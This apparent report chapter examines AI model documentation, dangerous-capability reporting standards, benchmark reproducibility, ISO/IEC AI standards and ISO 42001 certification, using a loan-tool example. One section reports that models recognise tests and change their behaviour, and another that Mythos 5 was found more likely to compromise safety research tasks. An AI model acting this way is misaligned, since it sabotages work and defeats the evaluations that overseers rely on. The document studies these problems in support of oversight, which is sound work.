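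Chae and colleagues also found that more popular models did not have fuller documentation. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained. The developer did matter, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. This doesn't contradict the 2022 finding that the top 100 models had better cards than average, because Chae and colleagues compared popular models only with each other. A buyer such as the bank therefore shouldn't expect a tool to have a good card just because it is popular.

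*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's design and evaluation metrics, about 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60 per cent mentioned bias. Much of the difference from the 15.4 per cent for evaluation in 2022 is probably due to method, since the Atlas counted even a superficial mention, while Liang and colleagues looked for a section.

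In a second exercise, the Atlas team had three language models judge the public documentation of 50 AI models. Each judge labelled a topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decided. This cost less than three dollars. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60. The documentation lost the most points on tests of deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200 (four per model). It lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child safety. (These totals use the weights in the paper's table, which lists 36 topics, although the number given in the text is 23.) Some of the 50 were vision models, for which a deception test may make no sense, so part of the shortfall may not be a fault.

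*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), a smaller study, examined ten real cards more closely, comparing them with 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation formats. Every card described the data, training or results in some way, but none explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, although Mitchell and colleagues had given factors their own section. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common this omission is, but half of them came from lists of cards that earlier researchers had identified as good.

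### What developers report about dangerous capabilities

All these surveys ask whether a card covers a topic. To judge a test result, a reader needs to know much more, especially when the claim is that a model could not help someone make a biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a reporting standard for such tests after consulting 23 experts from government, industry and elsewhere. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has 28 criteria in six groups:

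| Group | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, of what type, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards switched on, and how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
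| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, or why a comparison with them is unsuitable and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreement about it |

Elicitation matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. STREAM's criterion on ruling a capability in or out requires the developer to state how strong the evidence is in each direction. In its invented example, a developer decides in advance that a score under 60 per cent on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence against expert ability, because science students score 60 per cent and the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score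 above 60 per cent is only weak evidence that the model has the ability.

STREAM gives a model report one point, half a point or none for each criterion. It grades only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a thorough description of a poor test. The information must be in the model report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper.

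Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria because some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. Sixteen of the 23 were each met, fully or in part, by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of what results would have changed its conclusion.

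The figure of 16 combines the best results from all three companies, and the counts for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19.

All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies wrote their reports. As a precaution, two of them separately scored most tests before the group settled disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Anthropic's biological and chemical reporting as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed, and found none for DeepSeek's R1. The typical frontier model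 report of that spring was therefore probably worse than these three.

#### Two ways to score a virology test

OpenAI's report on o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with a single right answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59 per cent, so a reader could conclude that o3 was no better at virology.

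SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer to a question. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its ceiling. The harder format may also magnify small differences. In a hypothetical example, each question has five statements, and a model must judge all five correctly. A model that is right about each statement 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent, of the questions right. One that is right 81 per cent of the time gets 0.81⁵, or about 35 per cent. A gap of four points per statement therefore becomes one of about nine points in the score.

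The format may not explain everything, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI also could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after the o3 report. Still, the example shows what a reporting standard is for. Both models did score 59 per cent with one answer per question, but that result gave little support to the useful claim that o3 offered no more help with virology than o1. OpenAI named the format, but a non-specialist would not have known why it mattered.

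Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed progress but not how dangerous the new model might be. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder format of the test.

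### Can anyone repeat the result?

Suppose that a developer reports a score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. That could refer to the whole benchmark, to a selection of 500 problems or to one branch of mathematics. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a database that traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and metric, and flags what is missing. They applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. (The abstract gives 101,843 results and the body of the paper 101,955. The two also differ on whether the team interviewed 10 or 12 people.)

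They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric had a few settings needed to rerun a test. The basic ones are the maximum length of the model's answer and its "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary from one run to the next. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the 50,461 combinations. For tests of agents, the database had no information on the evaluation plan or the limits testers had set.

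In 180 cases where a developer and a third party had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, third parties had filled in 16.6 per cent of the basic fields on average and developers 0.0 per cent. The zero may partly reflect how the results reached the database, because a setting that a developer mentions on page 200 of a report may never be entered in a machine-readable table. However, a reader would also have trouble finding a setting reported that way.

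The study also found that, of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2 per cent had results from only one party, which nobody else had repeated. That party was often an outside tester rather than the developer. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1 per cent for agent benchmarks and 0.8 per cent for safety benchmarks.

In 94 of the 181 groups in the database where several organisations had reported the same metric (51.9 per cent), the scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold. This sample is small and probably unusual, because people may be more likely to rerun a test when they doubt the result. The threshold also takes no account of chance, and two answers can make a five-point difference on a 40-question test. The finding gives readers reason to ask about settings before comparing scores from different sources, but it doesn't show that half of all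 published scores are wrong.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims become harder to check as the stakes rise. Researchers usually publish the code and test set behind an ordinary image-recognition result, whereas a company may publish only a one-paragraph summary of its tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. The database supports this only in part, since independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for agent benchmarks. But benchmarks are the easiest kind of safety evidence to repeat. The argument is more convincing for tests in which experts probe a model by hand, because the developer often publishes neither the procedure nor the reason for its danger threshold.

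Outsiders also need to know whether a model saw the test questions during training. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that no major developer adequately disclosed this, and it gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100.

### Model reports in 2026

Newer reports contain more but are still hard to check. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's report on the two models with four earlier Anthropic reports and with others from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It judged Anthropic better than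 both at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing contamination (test material in the training data), though Anthropic had stopped giving some of the details.

Simula's most serious criticism is about how Anthropic presented one result. The UK's AI Safety Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result but, in Simula's view, gave it little prominence under a reassuring headline. All the completeness surveys described above would count the result as disclosed, so anyone building an assurance case from such a report needs to read the full results rather than rely on the developer's summary.

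Fable 5's safeguards also made independent testing harder, because they refuse some requests or hand them to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in one well-known index. Testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer gets. Both are reasonable, but they support different claims. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so testers without special access could not check its results.

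Long reports written quickly also contain mistakes. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from another model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected the model's name on figures in three sections and the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. Anthropic deserves credit for listing these changes, because someone who had cited the original version as evidence would otherwise have no way of knowing that a figure described a different model.

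### When a model recognises a test

A developer can report a test fully and accurately and still mislead readers if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Vishwarupe and colleagues quote, concludes that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". It adds that reliable testing before release has become harder.

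Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise the test. If a safe model passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.1, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. But if the unsafe model recognises the test half the time and then passes as often as a safe model would, its chance of passing rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the ratio falls to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. From a prior of 0.5, a pass then raises the probability that the model is safe to about 0.64 instead of 0.9. With these illustrative numbers, the test is only slightly stronger evidence than the developer's bare statement about subgroups in the bank's case, which had a ratio of 1.5.

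Vishwarupe and colleagues present reproducibility as the standard way to find distortions in measurement. Repeating a test can expose a wrong setting or a lucky run, but it helps less when the model can recognise the test, because a second laboratory will probably get the same misleading result. Access to the test materials would still help, since outsiders could rewrite the questions to look more like ordinary use and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

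Reporting standards have only begun to address test awareness. None of STREAM's 28 criteria mentions it by name. The framework behind Evaluation Cards lists it, alongside contamination and gaming, among the things evaluators should consider before running a test. Until developers routinely report whether a model showed signs of recognising a test, readers should look for that information when they see a good safety result and treat its absence as a defeater.

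### Why developers leave things out, and what they can do instead

Some laws require developers to publish certain information, but most of the content of a model report is still voluntary. Reed and colleagues could only suggest possible reasons why all three companies left out the same items. The most likely reasons and the remedies differ from item to item.

- **Security.** A sample question about a pathogen, or a full account of how testers got dangerous answers out of a model, might help an attacker. Developers can black out the sensitive words. OpenAI did this with biological questions in 2024, and readers could still see how hard the questions were.
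- **Contamination.** If a developer publishes its test, later models may train on the answers. One sample question carries little of that risk.
- **Trade secrets.** Details of prompts and tools may be commercially valuable. A developer can show them to an independent body, which then states publicly that the testing followed good practice.

Companies also have limited time, since they often test models and write model cards under pressure to release. That hardly excuses leaving out the simplest details, such as the number of questions in a test or the scores of human experts, which companies can often copy from the benchmark's paper.

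A third-party attestation is a public statement by an independent body. McCaslin and colleagues give developers credit for withheld details if the report confirms that a named kind of outsider, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen them, and if it includes that outsider's statement. In an assurance case, the attestation replaces the developer's word with third-party evidence, but only for what the outsider examined. An attestation that testers used suitable prompts doesn't support a claim that the model is safe. Attestations should therefore state what the outsider saw, when, and for which version.

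Readers also need to know the conditions an outside evaluator worked under, since one who had a week and limited access may have found nothing due to those limits alone. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a structured record of an evaluation's background and design choices, because developers have an interest in favourable results and selective reporting can make even a rigorous test misleading.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim in a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS should depend on how much others can inspect. If authors publish everything others need to rerun a test, they may draw ordinary scientific conclusions from it. If they show the material only to a confidential panel or approved auditors, they may draw strong but qualified conclusions. If nobody outside can see it, they may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that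 a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

This last rule would be strict for a developer with a sound but secret test, but it would also remove much of the advantage of keeping a test secret without good reason. The rule carries over easily to assurance cases. A developer that can share nothing about a weapons test could still claim that it ran one and saw no cause for concern, but it would have to let someone else examine the test before claiming that the model cannot help build a weapon.

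## What AI standards specify and which claims they can support

Developers' reports differ partly because each company chooses its own tests and way of describing the results. Standards can reduce these differences by giving everyone the same terms, procedures or formulas. However, most international AI standards leave each organisation to decide how good a result has to be. The bank can find an agreed formula for measuring wrongful rejections, but no agreed limit on how much the results may differ between men and women.

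### How SC 42 writes standards

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports that the subcommittee has 75 national standards bodies, 26 of them only observers, and more than 800 experts. Five working groups cover foundations, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. SC 42 also shares groups with committees on subjects such as health, finance and software testing.

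By September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more. The number published had reached 45 by April 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Britain's BSI divides the work on a standard into proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and publication. An ISO/IEC standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, according to *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. The SC 42 working group on computing methods lists a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) among its plans for five or more years ahead.

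### Requirements, guidance and reports

Requirements in a standard contain the word "shall", while guidance mostly uses "should" or "may". ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks, is guidance. NTIA quotes the standard's advice that top management "should consider" how to communicate its policies on AI risk to stakeholders. A company can follow this advice and describe how it did so, but an auditor cannot certify that the company conforms to it, because the advice sets no condition that the company must meet.

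Some requirements are easy to meet. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the management system standard known as ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to "determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". A company that briefly considers this and decides that it isn't relevant has probably conformed. Evidence that a company met such a requirement shows that it made a decision, but not that the decision was sensible.

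SC 42 publishes International Standards, Technical Specifications (TS) and Technical Reports (TR), but a document's type only partly indicates whether it sets requirements. A Technical Report gives information and sets no requirements. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, as does ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). ISO/IEC 42005 is a full International Standard, but it provides guidance rather than requirements for assessing an AI system's impact. Anyone who claims conformity in an assurance case should therefore name the clause and check that it states a requirement, using the word "shall".

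A subject can also move from one type of document to another. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as one that stops a saw when it senses a hand nearby. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. Nemko Digital, a testing company's AI business, describes the report as guidance and a foundation for later standards. SC 42 and an IEC committee are now drafting its three-part successor, TS 22440. The first part will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Until that part is published, a manufacturer can cite TR 5469 to explain its approach but can't claim to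 conform to it, because the report contains no requirements.

### The main documents and the claims they support

The table below gives the current edition of each main document. Each claim in the third column also needs a record showing that someone followed the document.

| Subject and current edition | Type of content | A claim it supports well | A claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
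| Management system: ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Requirements | The developer has a working process for finding and treating AI risks | The loan tool is fair |
| Risk management: ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | Guidance | The developer manages risk in a recognised way | The remaining risk is acceptable |
| Impact assessment: ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Guidance | The developer studied how the tool could affect applicants | The tool will not harm applicants |
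| Transparency: ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | Agreed terms and topics | The tool's documentation uses terms that other developers also use | The documentation is complete and true |
| Data quality: ISO/IEC 5259 series, including Part 2 (2024) and Part 5 (2025) | Measures, and a framework for senior managers | The developer measured the quality of its training data in a recognised way | A model trained on the data will perform well |
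| Bias: ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 and TS 12791:2024 | Background, and techniques for reducing bias | The developer used recognised techniques against bias | The gap between men and women is small enough |
| Robustness of neural networks: ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 and 24029-2:2023 | Overview, and mathematical methods of proof | The developer used a recognised method to check that small changes in the input do not alter the model's answer | The product copes with whatever customers enter |
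| Quality model: ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | Agreed list of qualities | The bank's list of requirements covers the main aspects of quality | The tool meets those requirements |
| Classification metrics: ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | Formulas, requirements and guidance | The developer calculated the error rates correctly on data the model had not seen | The error rates are low enough |
| Testing: ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 | Requirements and guidance | The testers chose their tests according to the system's risks | The system has no serious faults |
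| Functional safety: ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Background | The engineers considered known ways of making AI-controlled machinery safe | The machinery is safe |

Two of these editions are about to be replaced, so a citation should include the year as well as the number. The website arc42 reports that a new edition of the quality model has reached final draft. SC 42 also plans to replace TS 4213 with a full standard, and the draft is ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026).

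ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), is the document closest to a model card. It sorts information about a system into four levels: the context, the system, the model and the dataset. Shared terms would help with the inconsistent section names that the AI Transparency Atlas found in model cards. They would help less with missing results, because developers need not disclose every item. ISO/IEC 12792 gives examples of information that may be inappropriate or impossible to release, such as proprietary source code and the pay of people who labelled the data. It also allows an organisation to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure, so two developers could both use the taxonomy and publish very different amounts.

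The taxonomy does deal sensibly with products built on someone else's model. If the loan tool's developer had started from a general-purpose model, they could refer to the original documentation for how that model works, but write their own account of the tool's recommended uses. They could omit the general model's recommended uses if these were irrelevant to loans.

When a developer cites a robustness standard, the bank needs to check exactly what the developer analysed. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of a sample of test cases. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, points out that formal methods examine a model of the system, not the delivered product. A proof can therefore be correct even if the product fails, for example because of an error in the software that passes an application to the network. The bank would need separate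 evidence that the product matches what the developer analysed.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on each system's risks. ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), the final draft of another part, offers guidance on proofs, simulation and evaluation. Frontier developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will provide guidance on red teaming but is still at an early stage.

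### A management system: ISO/IEC 42001

An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 first chooses the scope of its management system, which may cover all or part of the company. In the standard, "organization" then means only the part within that scope, and "top management" means the people who run that part. Before relying on a developer's conformity, the bank should check that the scope includes the team that built the loan tool.

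Top management then writes an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the system. None of these requirements commits the developer to a particular level of fairness.

Next, the organisation sets its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses each risk and decides how to treat it. It must also assess the possible effects of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42001 calls the measures used to change or contain a risk "controls", with a note that they "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

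Annex A contains a reference list of controls. In a blog post on the annex, Mohandas counts 38 controls under nine objectives and explains that organisations do not have to adopt them all. They must write a statement of applicability, which records the controls they consider necessary and their reasons for including or excluding controls. They can also add their own controls. They then run the system, audit it internally, review the results and correct any failures to meet the requirements.

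Suppose the loan tool's developer decides that a gap of up to five percentage points in wrongful rejections is an acceptable risk. It measures a gap of four points in testing, records the result, accepts the risk and releases the tool. The developer may have met every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, but the bank's claim that the gap is no more than two points is false. The bank would therefore learn more from the developer's risk criteria and statement of applicability than from conformity alone.

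The standard is flexible because SC 42 wrote it for organisations of any size and type, and a limit that suits a lender could be far too loose for a hospital. A management system is also good evidence for some claims that a test cannot support. A test of version 2.1, for example, would do little to help the bank argue that the developer will notice and correct a fairness problem in the next version. Records showing that the developer found and fixed such problems in earlier versions would be much better evidence.

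### A measurement standard: ISO/IEC TS 4213

TS 4213 covers models that sort items into classes, as the loan tool does. It defines the common performance measures by counting four kinds of result. If "positive" means that an applicant would repay the loan, they are:

- true positives (TP), applicants who would repay and whom the tool approves;
- false negatives (FN), applicants who would repay and whom the tool rejects;
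- false positives (FP), applicants who would not repay and whom the tool approves;
- true negatives (TN), applicants who would not repay and whom the tool rejects.

Three of the measures are:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The wrongful rejection rate is FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus recall. Standard formulas prevent some misunderstandings, since two people who report recall under TS 4213 mean the same thing by it. But the choice of measure depends on the use, and some measures can hide the difference the bank cares about. The following invented results are for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 900 in each group who would repay.

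| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 855 | 810 |
| False negatives | 45 | 90 |
| False positives | 55 | 10 |
| True negatives | 45 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 5% | 10% |

A developer that published only accuracy and F1 could calculate both correctly and report almost no difference between the sexes, even though the tool wrongly rejects women twice as often as men. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most applicants would repay, so a tool that approved everyone would score 90 per cent too. The introduction to TS 4213 warns about this effect in unbalanced data.

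The specification also requires developers who compare models to test them all on the same data. The test data must not contain any samples from the training data, and developers must not use information from the test set to adjust a model's settings. These requirements rule out some common ways of getting an inflated score.

Other important provisions are only recommendations, such as the one that test data "should be representative of the intended use of the system". A developer could ignore this advice by testing the loan tool on applicants in another country, without breaking a requirement.

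Preventing "information leakage" is also a recommendation. In ISO/IEC's example, a model has to distinguish native from non-native speakers of Spanish. If different recordings of one person appear in both the training and the test data, the model may recognise the voice instead of judging the accent. Loan data could have the same problem if a customer applied twice and the developer used one application for training and the other for testing. The developer would meet the requirement that no sample appear in both sets, but the score could still be too high. The bank should ask whether the developer separated the data by customer.

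The bank should also check which model a published score describes. In cross-validation, a developer splits its data into parts and trains several models, holding back a different part for testing each time. Developers often then train a final model on all the data. TS 4213 states that cross-validation does not measure this final model's performance and gives only a rough idea of it. If the loan tool's card reports a cross-validated score, version 2.1 itself may be untested.

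TS 4213 specifies how to measure performance but sets no pass mark, so a developer can follow it well and still not know whether the tool is good enough. The bank has to choose the measure, the groups to compare and the largest gap it will accept. The planned replacement covers other tasks too, such as recommending products, but its stated scope is still methods of measurement.

### Why so few AI standards have a pass mark

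Deciding how much unfairness to allow is partly a moral and political choice. The campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology told NTIA that a standard for auditing bias might have to state how much a system's performance may vary by race or gender. NTIA found that standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions alone and may not be equipped to do so. It added that a standard without a fixed limit is easier to keep useful as technology changes.

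AI products also vary widely. Trenta notes that a weather satellite needs more reliable software than a bank, and that even a single task, such as labelling images, can be done with thousands of combinations of models, algorithms and training data. He concludes that an organisation can always measure its own product against its own target, but comparing different products is hard.

Trenta's formula for an overall quality score shows how much depends on the organisation:

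Q = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ)

Here Wᵢ is the weight given to a quality such as accuracy, Mᵢⱼ is the product's result on one measure of that quality, and Bᵢⱼ is the best known result on the same measure. Suppose tool A reaches 0.95 of the best result for accuracy and 0.70 for fairness, while tool B reaches 0.85 and 0.95. If the bank gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and fairness 0.2, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.87. With equal weights, A scores about 0.83 and B scores 0.90. Both calculations follow the formula, so a high score is hard to interpret without the weights and the reasons for them.

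Some standards contain target values. Trenta found an International Telecommunication Union standard that sets a target of 74.9 per cent accuracy for a particular network on a well-known collection of images. However, that standard is for testing AI processors, and the figure doesn't show whether that accuracy is enough for a use such as reading X-rays. Machinery safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail, as Adler and Klaes described. These examples suggest that experts can agree on numbers when the task is narrow and they agree about the harm. Agreeing on numbers for fairness in lending is harder because people disagree about both what fairness means and how much unfairness to tolerate.

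NTIA also cites critics who argue that standards bodies' reluctance to take a position has sometimes held back efforts to protect human rights. NTIA itself concludes that governments, the public and users cannot assume a company has managed its risks acceptably just because it complied with a standard that sets no limit. Laws or regulations have to set the limit. Where none exists, whoever writes the assurance case must choose one and defend it. If the bank chooses two percentage points, it cannot justify that number by citing TS 4213. It could instead explain how many people a two-point gap would affect, what it would cost to reduce the gap further, and whether applicants had any say in the decision.

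### Who can read the standards and help to write them

NTIA found that eleven standards commenters had cited, mostly ISO/IEC documents, cost more than $1,700 in total. The transparency taxonomy costs 181 Swiss francs for 45 pages, and even the draft replacement for TS 4213 costs at least €76.70 from the German standards body. Standards bodies fund their work partly through sales. These prices are small for a bank but a bigger obstacle for a rejected applicant or a local charity that wants to know what "tested to TS 4213" means. Free previews help, but they usually contain only the opening clauses.

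Drafts are even harder to see. In 2024 NTIA could not view the draft of ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment standard, without joining the process or getting access through a national body. ISO's committee page also requires a user account for working documents. Members of the public can comment once a draft reaches the enquiry stage, and some national bodies consult earlier. BSI, for example, invited comments on the proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the guidance part of the new functional safety specification. NTIA accepted that the process is open to people who make the effort, but it listed industry dominance among the main weaknesses of AI standards.

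Some organisations outside industry take part. ISO lists Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among those in formal liaison with SC 42, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a liaison at working group level. Liaison organisations review documents and can propose work, but only national bodies are members.

In 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 named the involvement of consumer and other social groups as a challenge. It responded a year later that a project proposed by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had joined the work programme, that the number of national bodies had grown by about 15 per cent, and that a third of member countries were developing nations. This is progress on geographic representation, but it only partly answers NTIA's criticism, because a new member country may send engineers from the same kinds of company. The plan does not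 break down the 800 experts by employer, which would answer the criticism more directly.

People who write assurance cases can at least reduce the access problem for their readers. If the bank relies on TS 4213, it can explain in plain words which rules its laboratory followed, which recommendations it did not follow, and why.

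## What conformity with a standard shows about a system

Suppose the developer of the loan tool sends the bank a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike the developer's model card, this is third-party evidence, because an outside body issued it after an audit. But the bank wants to know how the tool treats men and women, and the auditors mostly studied how the developer manages AI, through interviews, observation and records.

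### How an organisation gets a certificate

The developer first sets the scope of its management system and lists its controls in a statement of applicability. It then applies to a certification body, a company that audits organisations for a fee. As CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, points out, ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates itself.

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, lists many requirements of both standards clause by clause in its checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

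A certifier may not advise its client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not carry out the client's internal audits. Its auditors may point out room for improvement but may not recommend particular solutions. The people who did the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. These rules reduce the certifier's conflict of interest but do not remove it, because the client still pays the certifier.

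The developer chooses the scope, but the certifier must ensure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the system depends on something outside the scope, such as an outsourced function or a shared database, the developer's risk assessment must cover that dependence.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system on paper and judge whether the developer is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the developer follows its own policies and procedures, used its risk assessment to identify the controls it needs, and has achieved the objectives it set for the system. With the loan tool, an auditor might read the developer's procedure for fairness testing in stage 1, then pick several releases in stage 2 and ask for their test records.

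A developer can tell the certifier that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that the auditors saw the tool's code or training data.

Auditors also check only a sample of the records. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client that this makes their findings uncertain, and to include a disclaimer about sampling in the report. Suppose the developer has made 200 releases and skipped the fairness test on 10 of them. An auditor who picks 10 releases at random has about a 59 per cent chance of missing all the faulty ones. If the auditor picks 50, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The bank could ask how many records the auditors checked, but the certifier owns the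 audit report and treats most information about its clients as confidential.

When auditors find that the developer has not met a requirement, they record a "nonconformity". Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the developer has corrected any major nonconformities. For minor ones, an acceptable plan to correct them is enough. A newly certified developer may therefore still have known faults in its management system.

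The certificate must give the scope, the expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability. It must also make clear that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. EY's *Certificate n° 72849* (2025) uses typical wording, confirming that the consultancy's Italian company "has implemented and maintains" a conforming management system. An annex lists the activities covered, and the certificate is not valid without it, so a buyer who receives only the front page should ask for the rest.

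### Who checks the certifier

An accreditation body assesses whether a certifier is competent and follows the rules. Schellman, for example, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. It certified Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Anthropic (2025) and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*. Some certifiers have several accreditations. BSI (2026) announced accreditations from ANAB and the British and Dutch accreditation bodies.

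In NABCB's accreditation checklist, for example, the certifier states which of its own documents addresses each clause, and NABCB's assessors mark whether it complies. An accreditor's staff may also watch a certifier audit a client, but they are still assessing the certifier, just as the certifier is assessing the developer. All of them could do this work well without learning how often the loan tool wrongly rejects women.

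ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, as well as 24 hours of training and some audit experience. One year of AI-related work is probably enough to tell whether a company kept its test records, but it seems too little to judge whether a bias test was well designed, though members of an audit team can pool their technical knowledge and bring in experts. GovAI, a research organisation, told NTIA that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit cutting-edge models.

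Experienced auditors of AI management are scarce. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an audit team leader should normally have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year the standard was published, three information security audits are enough instead.

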